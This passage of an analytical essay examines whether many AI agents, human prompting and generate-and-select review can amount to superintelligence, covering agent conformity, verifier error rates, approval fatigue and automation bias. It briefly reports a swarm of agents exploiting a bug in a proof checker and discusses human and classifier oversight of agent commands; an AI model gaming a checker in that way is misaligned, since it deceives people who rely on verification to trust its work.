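Anthropic found similar conformity in much stronger models, on tasks with no right answer, where agents can't agree simply because they are all correct. In one case, 18 of 30 agents gave their copies of a project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating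 light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. But it also expects many agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would. For a group searching for new ideas, this is worse than ordinary duplication, because the group may leave the same ideas untried every time.

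### When each agent knows something different

Anthropic also tested whether groups could use knowledge that only some of their members had, a kind of test psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents have to choose between two candidates for a job. The facts they all share favour the first candidate, but each agent has also read something different that favours the second. Taken together, the facts clearly favour the second candidate.

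Groups of four agents discussed similar two-option choices about hiring, investment and property, then voted. Anthropic ran 400 trials with each model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

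The models could therefore reason about the evidence, and the groups failed because they did not bring it together. Human groups often fail in the same way. They talk about what everyone already knows, while people who know something the others don't either fail to mention it or give up once the others agree. Evans and colleagues treat human groups as evidence that intelligence is social. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply, objects that groups can also be collectively stupid.

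Useful ideas can also disappear when a model merges several answers. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model. A blend tends to favour points that several answers share, and an unusual idea may appear in only one.

Giving one agent all the facts is the obvious solution where possible. But hospitals may be unable to share their records, and a large project may produce more material than one agent can read. In such cases, the group should be compared with a single agent that has only some of the facts.

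An agent that trusts every colleague who disagrees will use hidden facts better but will also believe more lies. Anthropic showed this risk with another test, in which an agent had to choose routes and make similar decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions between the reports. Older models were easier to mislead. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a better model can ease this trade-off, and changing the model can improve a group's judgement a great deal without adding agents.

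### The case for diverse teams

The philosophers Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep discoveries are more likely to come from diverse groups of agents than from one extremely intelligent agent. Much of their evidence is from the history of science. For example, working out the structure of DNA took both Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work, which revealed constraints on the structure, and the different methods James Watson and Francis Crick used to turn those constraints into a full model.

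Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In Hong and Page's model, each problem-solver has a few methods for improving an answer and gets stuck when none of them works. The best solvers tend to have similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places. A varied group of weaker solvers can do better because when one is stuck, another may have a method that works. In the drug project, the best chemistry model might produce a molecule that binds well but be unable to make it less toxic. A second copy would get stuck at the same point, while a weaker model trained on toxicity might identify which part to change.

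Diversity can also stop a group from settling on an answer too early. For decades, most researchers thought excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, and in the 1980s it turned out to be right. A more uniform community might have dropped the idea. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that it is hard for one researcher to be both careful and adventurous, so a community does better with some researchers of each kind.

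They hold that none of this depends on anything specifically human. That is most convincing for the problem of getting stuck, since copies of a model clearly share habits. It is less convincing for caution and boldness, because a person's temperament is hard to change, while a developer can prompt one model to speculate freely and then prompt it again to look for mistakes.

The problem in the ulcer example can also be solved without using different models. In its work on fluid motion, OpenAI assigned opposite answers to different groups of agents, which kept both possibilities under investigation even though the agents ran on the same model. Separate groups also have less opportunity to conform, and Singer and Garzino Demo themselves favour partly independent clusters. However, such instructions can only protect an option that somebody has thought of, so they don't help if every copy overlooks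 the same approach.

The experiments with mixed teams support the general idea, but the gains were modest. Models from three different families still counted as fewer than three independent members. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, the larger Qwen model produced even less varied teams than the small one. If this pattern continues, combining the leading companies' models may add less variety as the models improve. But developers may be able to create more variety on purpose. The economist Phil Trammell expects that they could eventually train AI teams to be more diverse than human ones, though he considers the present lack of diversity a severe limitation.

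A diverse team must also be able to use what its members contribute. Hong and Page assume in their model that everyone can recognise a better answer, and that some solver can always improve on an answer that is not yet the best. The first assumption is reasonable when a program can check a proof, but it failed for most of the groups choosing between job candidates, which chose the wrong person even though their members together had the knowledge they needed.

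### Can many ordinary minds equal one better mind?

Adding minds helps most when any one attempt at a problem is unlikely to succeed but could. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof. A million independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of finding it, and three million about 95%, provided that somebody can recognise the proof. If the problem requires an idea that the model cannot form, the chance is zero no matter how many copies run. The two cases are very hard to tell apart, because we would expect a thousand attempts to fail in both.

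Many difficult problems can also be divided into parts that ordinary minds can solve. A group can then do what no member could do alone, as in a large engineering project, without anyone having to understand the whole. The case for a better mind is strongest when the parts of a problem only make sense together, because someone must understand the problem before the group can divide it.

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could do by first building another system. His three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) all have the same indirect reach, but he thought a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that are, in practice, beyond the direct reach of the other two. A billion ordinary minds might therefore be able to solve any problem that a better mind could,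 but for some problems they would have to build the better mind first.

Genewein and colleagues put the most weight on the number of systems. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to argue that this would not be a step from AGI to superintelligence. Such numbers may be plausible, because if the trends of the past decade continued for another ten years, developers could run more than eight billion AI systems for each one they can run today. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that large groups could go far beyond human level even if individual systems stopped improving near that level.

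Their definition of superintelligence helps this argument because it compares results and does not require a new kind of understanding. A billion fast workers could easily do more than ten thousand experts on work that is easy to divide. But the system has to win on virtually all tasks, and the human side can use its best individual when a group would not help. On a problem that depends on one exceptional insight, copies of an average mind would have to match the best human expert. Running faster would help them try more ideas, but it might not be enough.

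Genewein and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They point out that simply giving a search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that progress comes from knowing better where to look. Their argument about billions of copies is therefore a good reason to take large groups seriously, but it does not establish that quantity can replace quality.

### Whether more agents can build a better model

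If a group can reach some abilities only by building a better mind, it matters how much additional agents would speed up AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are optimistic about this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They note that training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same computers could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They expect that number to reach the millions by the time AI can do all of AI research and development, which would be like having millions of top researchers if each copy matched one.

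Better software would then let the same computers run more or better AI researchers, who could improve the software again. Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once the number of researchers has doubled, progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Eth and Davidson measure this by how many times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort, so progress speeds up if the figure is above 1. For image recognition, they cite a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

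Naam is much more doubtful about what the extra researchers would achieve. He writes that agents add speed more than intelligence, and by intelligence he means the ability to solve harder problems. He expects AI research to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs to keep accelerating by itself, and doubts that even a billion copies of today's models could produce them. He also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. These figures are a useful warning against treating AI activity as progress, but the number of experiments also depends on the available computing power, so it does not measure how well the agents think.

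One of Naam's charts compares the gains from parallel agents in experiments with the gains that models of an intelligence explosion assume, for up to 100 agents. Another extends both curves to a billion agents, where the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the experiments. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it extends the curves by a factor of ten million, and a small change in their shape near the beginning could make an enormous difference at the end.

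The charts also scale each curve so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one unit. This makes it easy to compare how quickly the curves flatten, but it doesn't show how large the initial gains were. If an experiment measures the share of questions a team answers correctly, its curve has to flatten as the score approaches 100%, even if the team could have solved harder questions.

Naam's extrapolation also assumes that agents will keep working together as they do today. Mythos 5's much better score at pooling facts suggests that this can change from one model to the next. Naam accepts that the curves may change, that he has less data than he would like, and that he will have to update his view as more arrives.

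Speed is also harder to separate from ability than he implies in his summary. A single agent might have needed up to a century for the work behind OpenAI's proof about fluid motion, so for practical purposes the extra speed made the result possible. But we can't tell from one success how much the number of agents mattered. Someone would have to run 100 and 1,000 agents on the same problem to find out.

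Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds a problem that affects both sides. Standard models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and then make more. Agents also have to avoid duplicating one another's plans. He suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

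This is a serious problem for Eth and Davidson. Their chart of future progress leaves out what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect, in which people working at the same time duplicate or obstruct one another's research. Their estimates of how software improves include some of this effect because they come from real research fields. But those fields grew over years, and their researchers had different training and ideas. A sudden increase to millions of nearly identical researchers could produce far more duplication.

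However, Trammell thinks the limit on useful researchers could rise with better ways to divide work, simulate experiments and share results, which AI could help develop. If these tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, an intelligence explosion could proceed much as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly, it could take longer or never begin. So curves measured with today's tools cannot establish what a billion agents could do with better ones.

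Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before they start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Fixing the time would also help to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the tendency of research to get harder as it advances. If the useful number of agents stayed in the hundreds even with much better tools, it would be hard to argue that millions of copies could do the work of millions of researchers.

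## What people contribute by writing the prompts

Nearly every system described so far began with a prompt that a person wrote. OpenAI chose the problem about fluid motion, for example, and Levent Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. If prompts like these add ability, some of the intelligence people attribute to the system comes from its users. If they only set a target, the system would be just as capable without its users.

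### The "human obsolescence" test

One way to tell the difference is the stricter test of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues rejected, under which a system must do virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. If *P*(*S*) is the system's score on a general measure of intelligence, and *P*(*S* + *H*) is its score with people's help, the ability that people add is:

*P*(*S* + *H*) − *P*(*S*)

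People are obsolete as a source of ability when their contribution falls to about zero. A system can beat every expert and still not meet this bar, because an expert who is weaker overall may notice something the system missed. Genewein and colleagues think this bar could be quite a bit higher than their own, since people with good AI tools may keep contributing long after AI has overtaken the experts.

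They argue that people would still have to direct such a system towards worthwhile results. This can be true even when people add no ability. Each task in the Legg–Hutter score comes with its own standard of success, so the score doesn't measure how well people choose which task deserves the effort. A person who chooses well may therefore determine whether the result is worth having without raising the score.

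A weakness of this argument is that a system might learn to predict what people want from their messages, their past choices and what they pay for. People would still matter because the system would serve their wants, but they might not have to write prompts.

### Five jobs in one prompt

A person writing a prompt can choose the problem, define success, supply facts, split the task or correct the work along the way. Some of these contributions add much more ability than others.

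When a task stands alone, the person who chooses it contributes only direction. In a long research programme, choosing problems also contributes ability, because a well-chosen result makes the next ones easier and researchers spend years learning to recognise a promising question. Models can propose problems too, but their choices may lack variety, as they did in Anthropic's swarms.

Defining success is also mostly direction, and in some fields it takes almost no work. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave the model more than 30 open problems in optimisation, the search for the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints. Each prompt contained a file with the problem, named its type, and told the model to "discover and prove best possible lower and upper bounds". If the aim is to minimise cost, any solution gives an upper bound, and a proof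 that no solution can be cheaper than some amount gives a lower bound. The problem is solved when the two bounds are equal. A single agent, working for about half an hour on average, outperformed all the software that people had designed for such problems. Rybin also told the model to design specialised algorithms, and this hint about method may have added a little to its ability.

A system clearly gains ability when the prompt gives it facts it lacks, because it does better with them. Models can now find much public information themselves, and Rybin's agents were allowed to search the internet. People still have to supply what nobody has published, such as why an earlier experiment failed.

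Models have largely taken over splitting tasks into parts, as Claude did in its work on the zeta function. They do this less well when the parts depend heavily on one another, and the swarms that built fantasy games still needed considerable human direction.

A correction adds to the system's ability when the person sees a mistake that the model would not have found. But some corrections are changes of mind. If the biologist sees the first candidates and decides to accept a weaker drug that costs less, the system has not made a mistake, and a more capable model would have needed the same message. Counts of how often people step in usually don't separate changes of mind from corrected mistakes.

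### A vague prompt and a precise one

Suppose the biologist types, "Find a drug that blocks this protein in the parasite." The system generates three hundred molecules and narrows them to three. The table gives invented figures for how much of each molecule it takes to block half of the parasite's protein, and half of a similar protein in people. A lower figure means a stronger effect.

| Molecule | Parasite's protein (nanomolar) | Human protein (nanomolar) | Ratio | Lasts a year at 40 °C |
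|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 5 | No |
| B | 8 | 1,600 | 200 | No |
| C | 20 | 3,000 | 150 | Yes |

A crude system that took the prompt literally would return A, the strongest blocker. But a slightly higher dose of A would also block the human protein and could make patients ill. A good general model has learned that drug designers want a large ratio between the two figures, so it adds that requirement itself and returns B.

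But the biologist wants to send the drug to rural clinics that have no refrigerators. A more precise prompt would specify a drug that blocks the parasite's protein at least 100 times more strongly than the human one and lasts a year at 40 °C. Given this prompt, the same system returns C.

Only half of the extra detail made a difference. The model already knew about the ratio, but it could not have learned about the clinics from pharmacology. A better model might have noticed the gap and asked how the clinics would store the drug, but the biologist would still have had to answer. As models improve, expert advice in a prompt should therefore matter less, while local facts should matter about as much as before.

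In one experiment, Rybin gave GPT-6.2 Astra a small image-recognition network with 4.6 million weights and asked it to minimise a formula that combined the network's error on its training images with a penalty for large weights. Astra kept improving the score, and the network eventually classified every training image correctly. But it classified only about 70% of new images correctly, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Astra had done what the prompt asked, but the formula was a poor measure of what people want from such a network.

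Rybin notes that he worded the task as a search for bounds rather than as training a neural network, and that Astra did not use the usual training methods. The wording may explain this, but he did not repeat the experiment with the other wording. Changing the form of the penalty did not help.

### How often people still have to step in

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI already wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and concluded that AI was automating some parts of it while people remained involved.

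This is good evidence that people were still part of the process, but it does not measure how much ability they added. A one-line answer to a model's question may count the same as a day of redesign. To apply the obsolescence test, Google would have to repeat a sample of the changes without the person and compare the results. But even brief steering can limit how fast the work goes, just as sequential steps limit a team of agents.

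By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was giving AI more credit. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This is hard to reconcile fully with the October finding, although AI could help with many steps before the whole process becomes measurably faster. His remark does not conflict with the 88%, because he was describing AI that assists researchers.

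Some systems need people only at the beginning and the end. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), who work at Google, describe an 11-hour run in which the model worked unsupervised on the company's own toolkit for building agents. They supplied prompts and files of rules, and the toolkit came with nearly 17,000 automatic tests for checking changes. The run cut the time the toolkit needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%. Two of the model's optimisations went into the finished software, and the engineers rejected four others in review. Years of earlier human work had gone into the tests, so the prompt was only part of how people defined success.

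Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could find the main idea themselves when given a clear goal. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked agents to invent a training method that would match one in a recent paper by human researchers. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper. Their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

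More precise instructions about the goal would probably not have closed this gap, because the agents lacked a good enough idea. But these early results involve only one human method, which may have been unusually hard to match. And because Owen and Bye compared agents with a finished human paper, an experiment in which a researcher gave the agents occasional hints would reveal more about the value of prompting.

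### The minimum-spanning-tree paper

Six weeks later, three computer scientists described almost the opposite experience. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight could be, for example, the length of cable between two towns. Researchers wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. The best earlier methods either made random choices or were very slightly slower.

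*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes three authors who credit the main ideas behind their result entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the result, then simplified and clarified it. On this account, people added almost nothing to the discovery, and choosing the problem took little insight because it was already so well known.

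Other researchers could then ask new questions about the result. The theorem guarantees that the number of comparisons between links stays below some fixed multiple of the number of links, but that multiple could be enormous. One researcher soon reported a limit of 944 comparisons per link. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) adapts part of the new method to reduce the limit to 5.824, and also proves that some networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per link for any algorithm. Limits of 944 and 5.824 both count as linear, so the improvement matters only to someone who cares about the size of the multiple.

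The problem was also unusually well suited to a model because it can be stated exactly, the relevant research is public, and an expert can check the answer. The biologist's drug project has none of these advantages. One success also doesn't show how often such prompts work, since people rarely write papers about the ones that fail.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz saw a different role for people when an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems, and Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which Moshkovitz describes the paper presenting the proof as impossible to read without AI help. When asked to explain one part of the proof, Astra had to combine claims from all over the text.

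Moshkovitz still thinks a proof with a more natural construction may exist, and imagines a future that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out. A second proof would add nothing on the obsolescence test, which counts solved problems, but it could be very valuable to mathematicians who want to understand why the theorem is true.

### When a person and a model do better together

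*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 controlled experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared a person, an AI system and the two together on the same task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. This shortfall averaged 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a median result down to about the 41st percentile.

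People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. Suppose that a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 63% of the questions, and they disagree on 34%. If the person decides each disagreement and picks the right side with probability *d*, the pair's accuracy is:

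0.63 + 0.34*d*

This exceeds the model's 90% only if *d* is above about 79%, so the person has to be much better at judging disagreements than at answering the questions. If the model were only as accurate as the person, at 70%, *d* would only have to be above 50%. If the model were right 99% of the time, the person would have to judge nearly 98% of the disagreements correctly. As the model improves, it becomes harder for a person to help by overruling it, and the competitive pressure to remove the person grows.

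These older experiments mostly involved decisions, and many did not involve prompts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested conversations with language models directly. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and what to do about it. Some could consult a model, while a control group used whatever methods they normally would.

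When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and did not always adopt a model's correct suggestions.

Skill at prompting also seems to differ from skill at the task. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed how 667 people solved problems alone and with a model. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with the model, but not when working alone. This makes sense if writing a good prompt depends on working out what the model does not yet know.

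Both studies used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and newer models may be better at getting users to supply details they have left out. In the medical study, the test of the model alone also makes it look better than it would in practice, because real patients do not arrive with a complete written description of their illness. A model that asked about the missing symptoms could do much of the work of writing a good prompt, but the patient would still need to answer.

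## Reviewing outputs and discarding the bad ones

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found or described in advance, so they can get useful work from an unreliable system by asking for many attempts and discarding the failures. The biologist does this when choosing a few molecules from three hundred. This method is called generate-and-select, and how much it adds to a system's ability depends mostly on how well the verifier separates good outputs from bad ones.

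### Why more attempts cannot make up for a weak verifier

Suppose each of the 300 molecules has a 1% chance of being good, independently of the others. On average, three will be good. The chance that all 300 are bad is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one is good.

The biologist still has to find those three among 297 bad ones. If the review accepts 95% of good molecules and 5% of bad ones, it will accept about 3 good molecules and 15 bad ones, so only about 16% of what it accepts is good. If it accepts only 0.1% of the bad ones, about 91% is good. In general, if a share *p* of the outputs is good, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of the good outputs and a share *f* of the bad ones, the good share of what it accepts is:

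*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When good outputs are rare, *f* matters far more than *t*. A review that accepted every good molecule and 5% of the bad ones would raise the share of good molecules among those accepted from 16% to only 17%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a system ends up with a good output when it picks at random from those its verifier accepted. The table applies the formula to the biologist's two reviews.

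| Attempts | At least one is good | Final pick is good if the review accepts 5% of bad ones | Final pick is good if it accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 50 | 39% | 15% | 37% |
| 300 | 95% | 16% | 87% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 16% | 91% |

With the weaker review, going from 50 attempts to 3,000 achieves almost nothing. But even that review is useful if a better check follows, because it cuts the number of laboratory tests from 300 to about 18. A second review with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted outputs that are good to about 78% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but a reviewer who just looks again will probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

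Real attempts are not independent either. Iyengar analysed 128 mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, solved 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them at least once. The model actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of attempts, it produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

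Discarding outputs can also make a system worse when it has no other outputs to use instead. In one set of software repairs, a single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Discarding the repairs that an AI verifier rejected lowered this to 25.1%, because some of them were correct.

### Which kinds of work are easiest to check

The cost and reliability of checking vary greatly between fields. The table ranks four kinds of work from easiest to hardest.

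| Work | Usual check | Typical time | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | A program checks every step | Seconds to hours | A proof of something other than what people meant |
| Code with tests | A program runs the code | Seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers, and poor design |
| Laboratory results | An experiment | Days to years | Chance results, and effects that appear only outside the laboratory |
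| Strategy and policy | Expert judgement, then events | Often years | Plausible plans that fail |

A proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no false proofs, so a mathematician can let a model make a million bad attempts and keep the one that passes. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they asked. They also depend on the checker having no bugs, and a swarm of agents has already exploited a bug in one such checker.

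Tests are a weaker guarantee. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI explains that the tests attached to a change often check for that particular solution, so they can fail a different solution that works equally well.

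The same tests can also become less reliable as models improve. Iyengar compared the standard tests for a set of short programming tasks with more thorough tests. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's mistakes were probably subtler. It also made fewer mistakes, so its users could still be better off, but anyone relying on the tests would need to measure the tests' error rate again after changing the model.

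In laboratory science, generating ideas can be much faster than checking them, because an experiment can go no faster than the chemistry or biology involved. A biologist can use simulations to discard most molecules quickly, but a mistake in the simulation affects every score it produces.

Strategy and policy are the hardest to check because people can rarely try the same decision many times. The outcome may take years, other events influence it, and nobody can see what the rejected plan would have done. Until the outcome is known, reviewers can only judge a plan by their own views, so they may reject one that is better than anything they would have thought of. Small trials can help test some policies, such as a new way of teaching reading, but not others, such as a peace treaty.

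This ranking helps explain why generate-and-select has been so productive in mathematics. Those results are limited evidence about superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to outperform experts on all four kinds of work.

### Discarding a draft and undoing an action

Generate-and-select works because failed attempts, such as a file of 297 bad molecules, do little harm. But an agent that can send emails, delete files or order chemicals may do damage before anyone looks at the result. People can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't undo sending a confidential document to a stranger. Reviewers therefore have to check such actions beforehand, when they can see only the proposed command and must work out what it would do.

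Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of requests. That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

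A test by Anthropic, described on the developer website Hyrax, provides stronger evidence. People blocked dangerous commands in only 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so blocking rates alone do not show whether people or the classifier review better. However, Anthropic reports that automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

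Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with about 3% of individual requests. Plans may need changing more often, but people probably also read them more carefully. A person who reviews one plan may therefore provide more protection than one who approves two hundred steps. People can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions cannot affect anything outside, then inspect the result and discard it if it is bad. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability, and that agents needing internet access are harder to contain.

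### More software flaws than people can check and fix

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses Claude models to search for security flaws, including flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms check some of the findings and report the real ones to the people who maintain the software. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers directly. Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

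| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck. Maintainers had received reports of 5,083 flaws that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn, and the ledger marked 217 of these as fixed.

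The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's total is almost three times as high, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some fixes were surely still being written and tested, but the backlog was growing quickly. Between 8 September and 2 November the models found 11,813 more possible flaws, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 15.

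Both review and repair caused delays. Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026). It had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000. Less than a month later, it had found nearly 9,000 more, but outside firms had reviewed only a few hundred more.

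Anthropic responded by letting maintainers request scans and check the findings themselves. This removes a delay at Anthropic but gives the maintainers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had reviewed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were low severity, and he had not yet decided on the other 9.

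These results look very different from the 94.2% of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real. Curl is only one project, and its reports may not have been typical. The standards also differ. Anthropic counts a flaw as real if a security firm confirms it, even if the maintainer would not fix it, for example because attackers could not normally reach the faulty code. A verifier's error rate therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as a good output.

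Finding flaws faster makes software safer only if somebody can check and fix them. Models can also write patches, which should speed up repairs, but maintainers would still have to review them because a bad patch can break software that millions of people use.

### Automation bias

Human reviewers can also be too trusting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

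The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the clearest measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 ratings, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the mammograms correctly.

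| Radiologists' experience | When the suggested rating was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists somewhat less often, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions and made an unusually high share of them wrong, so these figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work. They do show how much a reviewer's accuracy can depend on the advice under review.

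The effect is much smaller in some settings. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before they saw an AI recommendation. Members of the general public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the United States Military Academy 3.9% of the time. The cadets' training may have helped, but they also differ from the public in other ways. Both rates may be low partly because participants decided before seeing the advice, which is known to reduce over-reliance.

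The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably. A review system should therefore make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it.

Automation bias is most harmful when people are meant to catch the AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions for which confidence was low and human judgement was most needed. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing its suggestions made people much more accurate on the questions it got right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy on those it got wrong, where they adopted its answer more often than not.

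AI advice can still be useful overall. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. The people who gain most from AI advice may therefore also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Work the reviewer cannot understand

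More time does not help a reviewer who cannot follow the work. Mathematicians already face this problem with some proofs. Dana Moshkovitz found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help. If a proof is written in Lean, software can check it, so people can trust the result without understanding every step. They have no such software for checking an economic plan or a new theory of disease.

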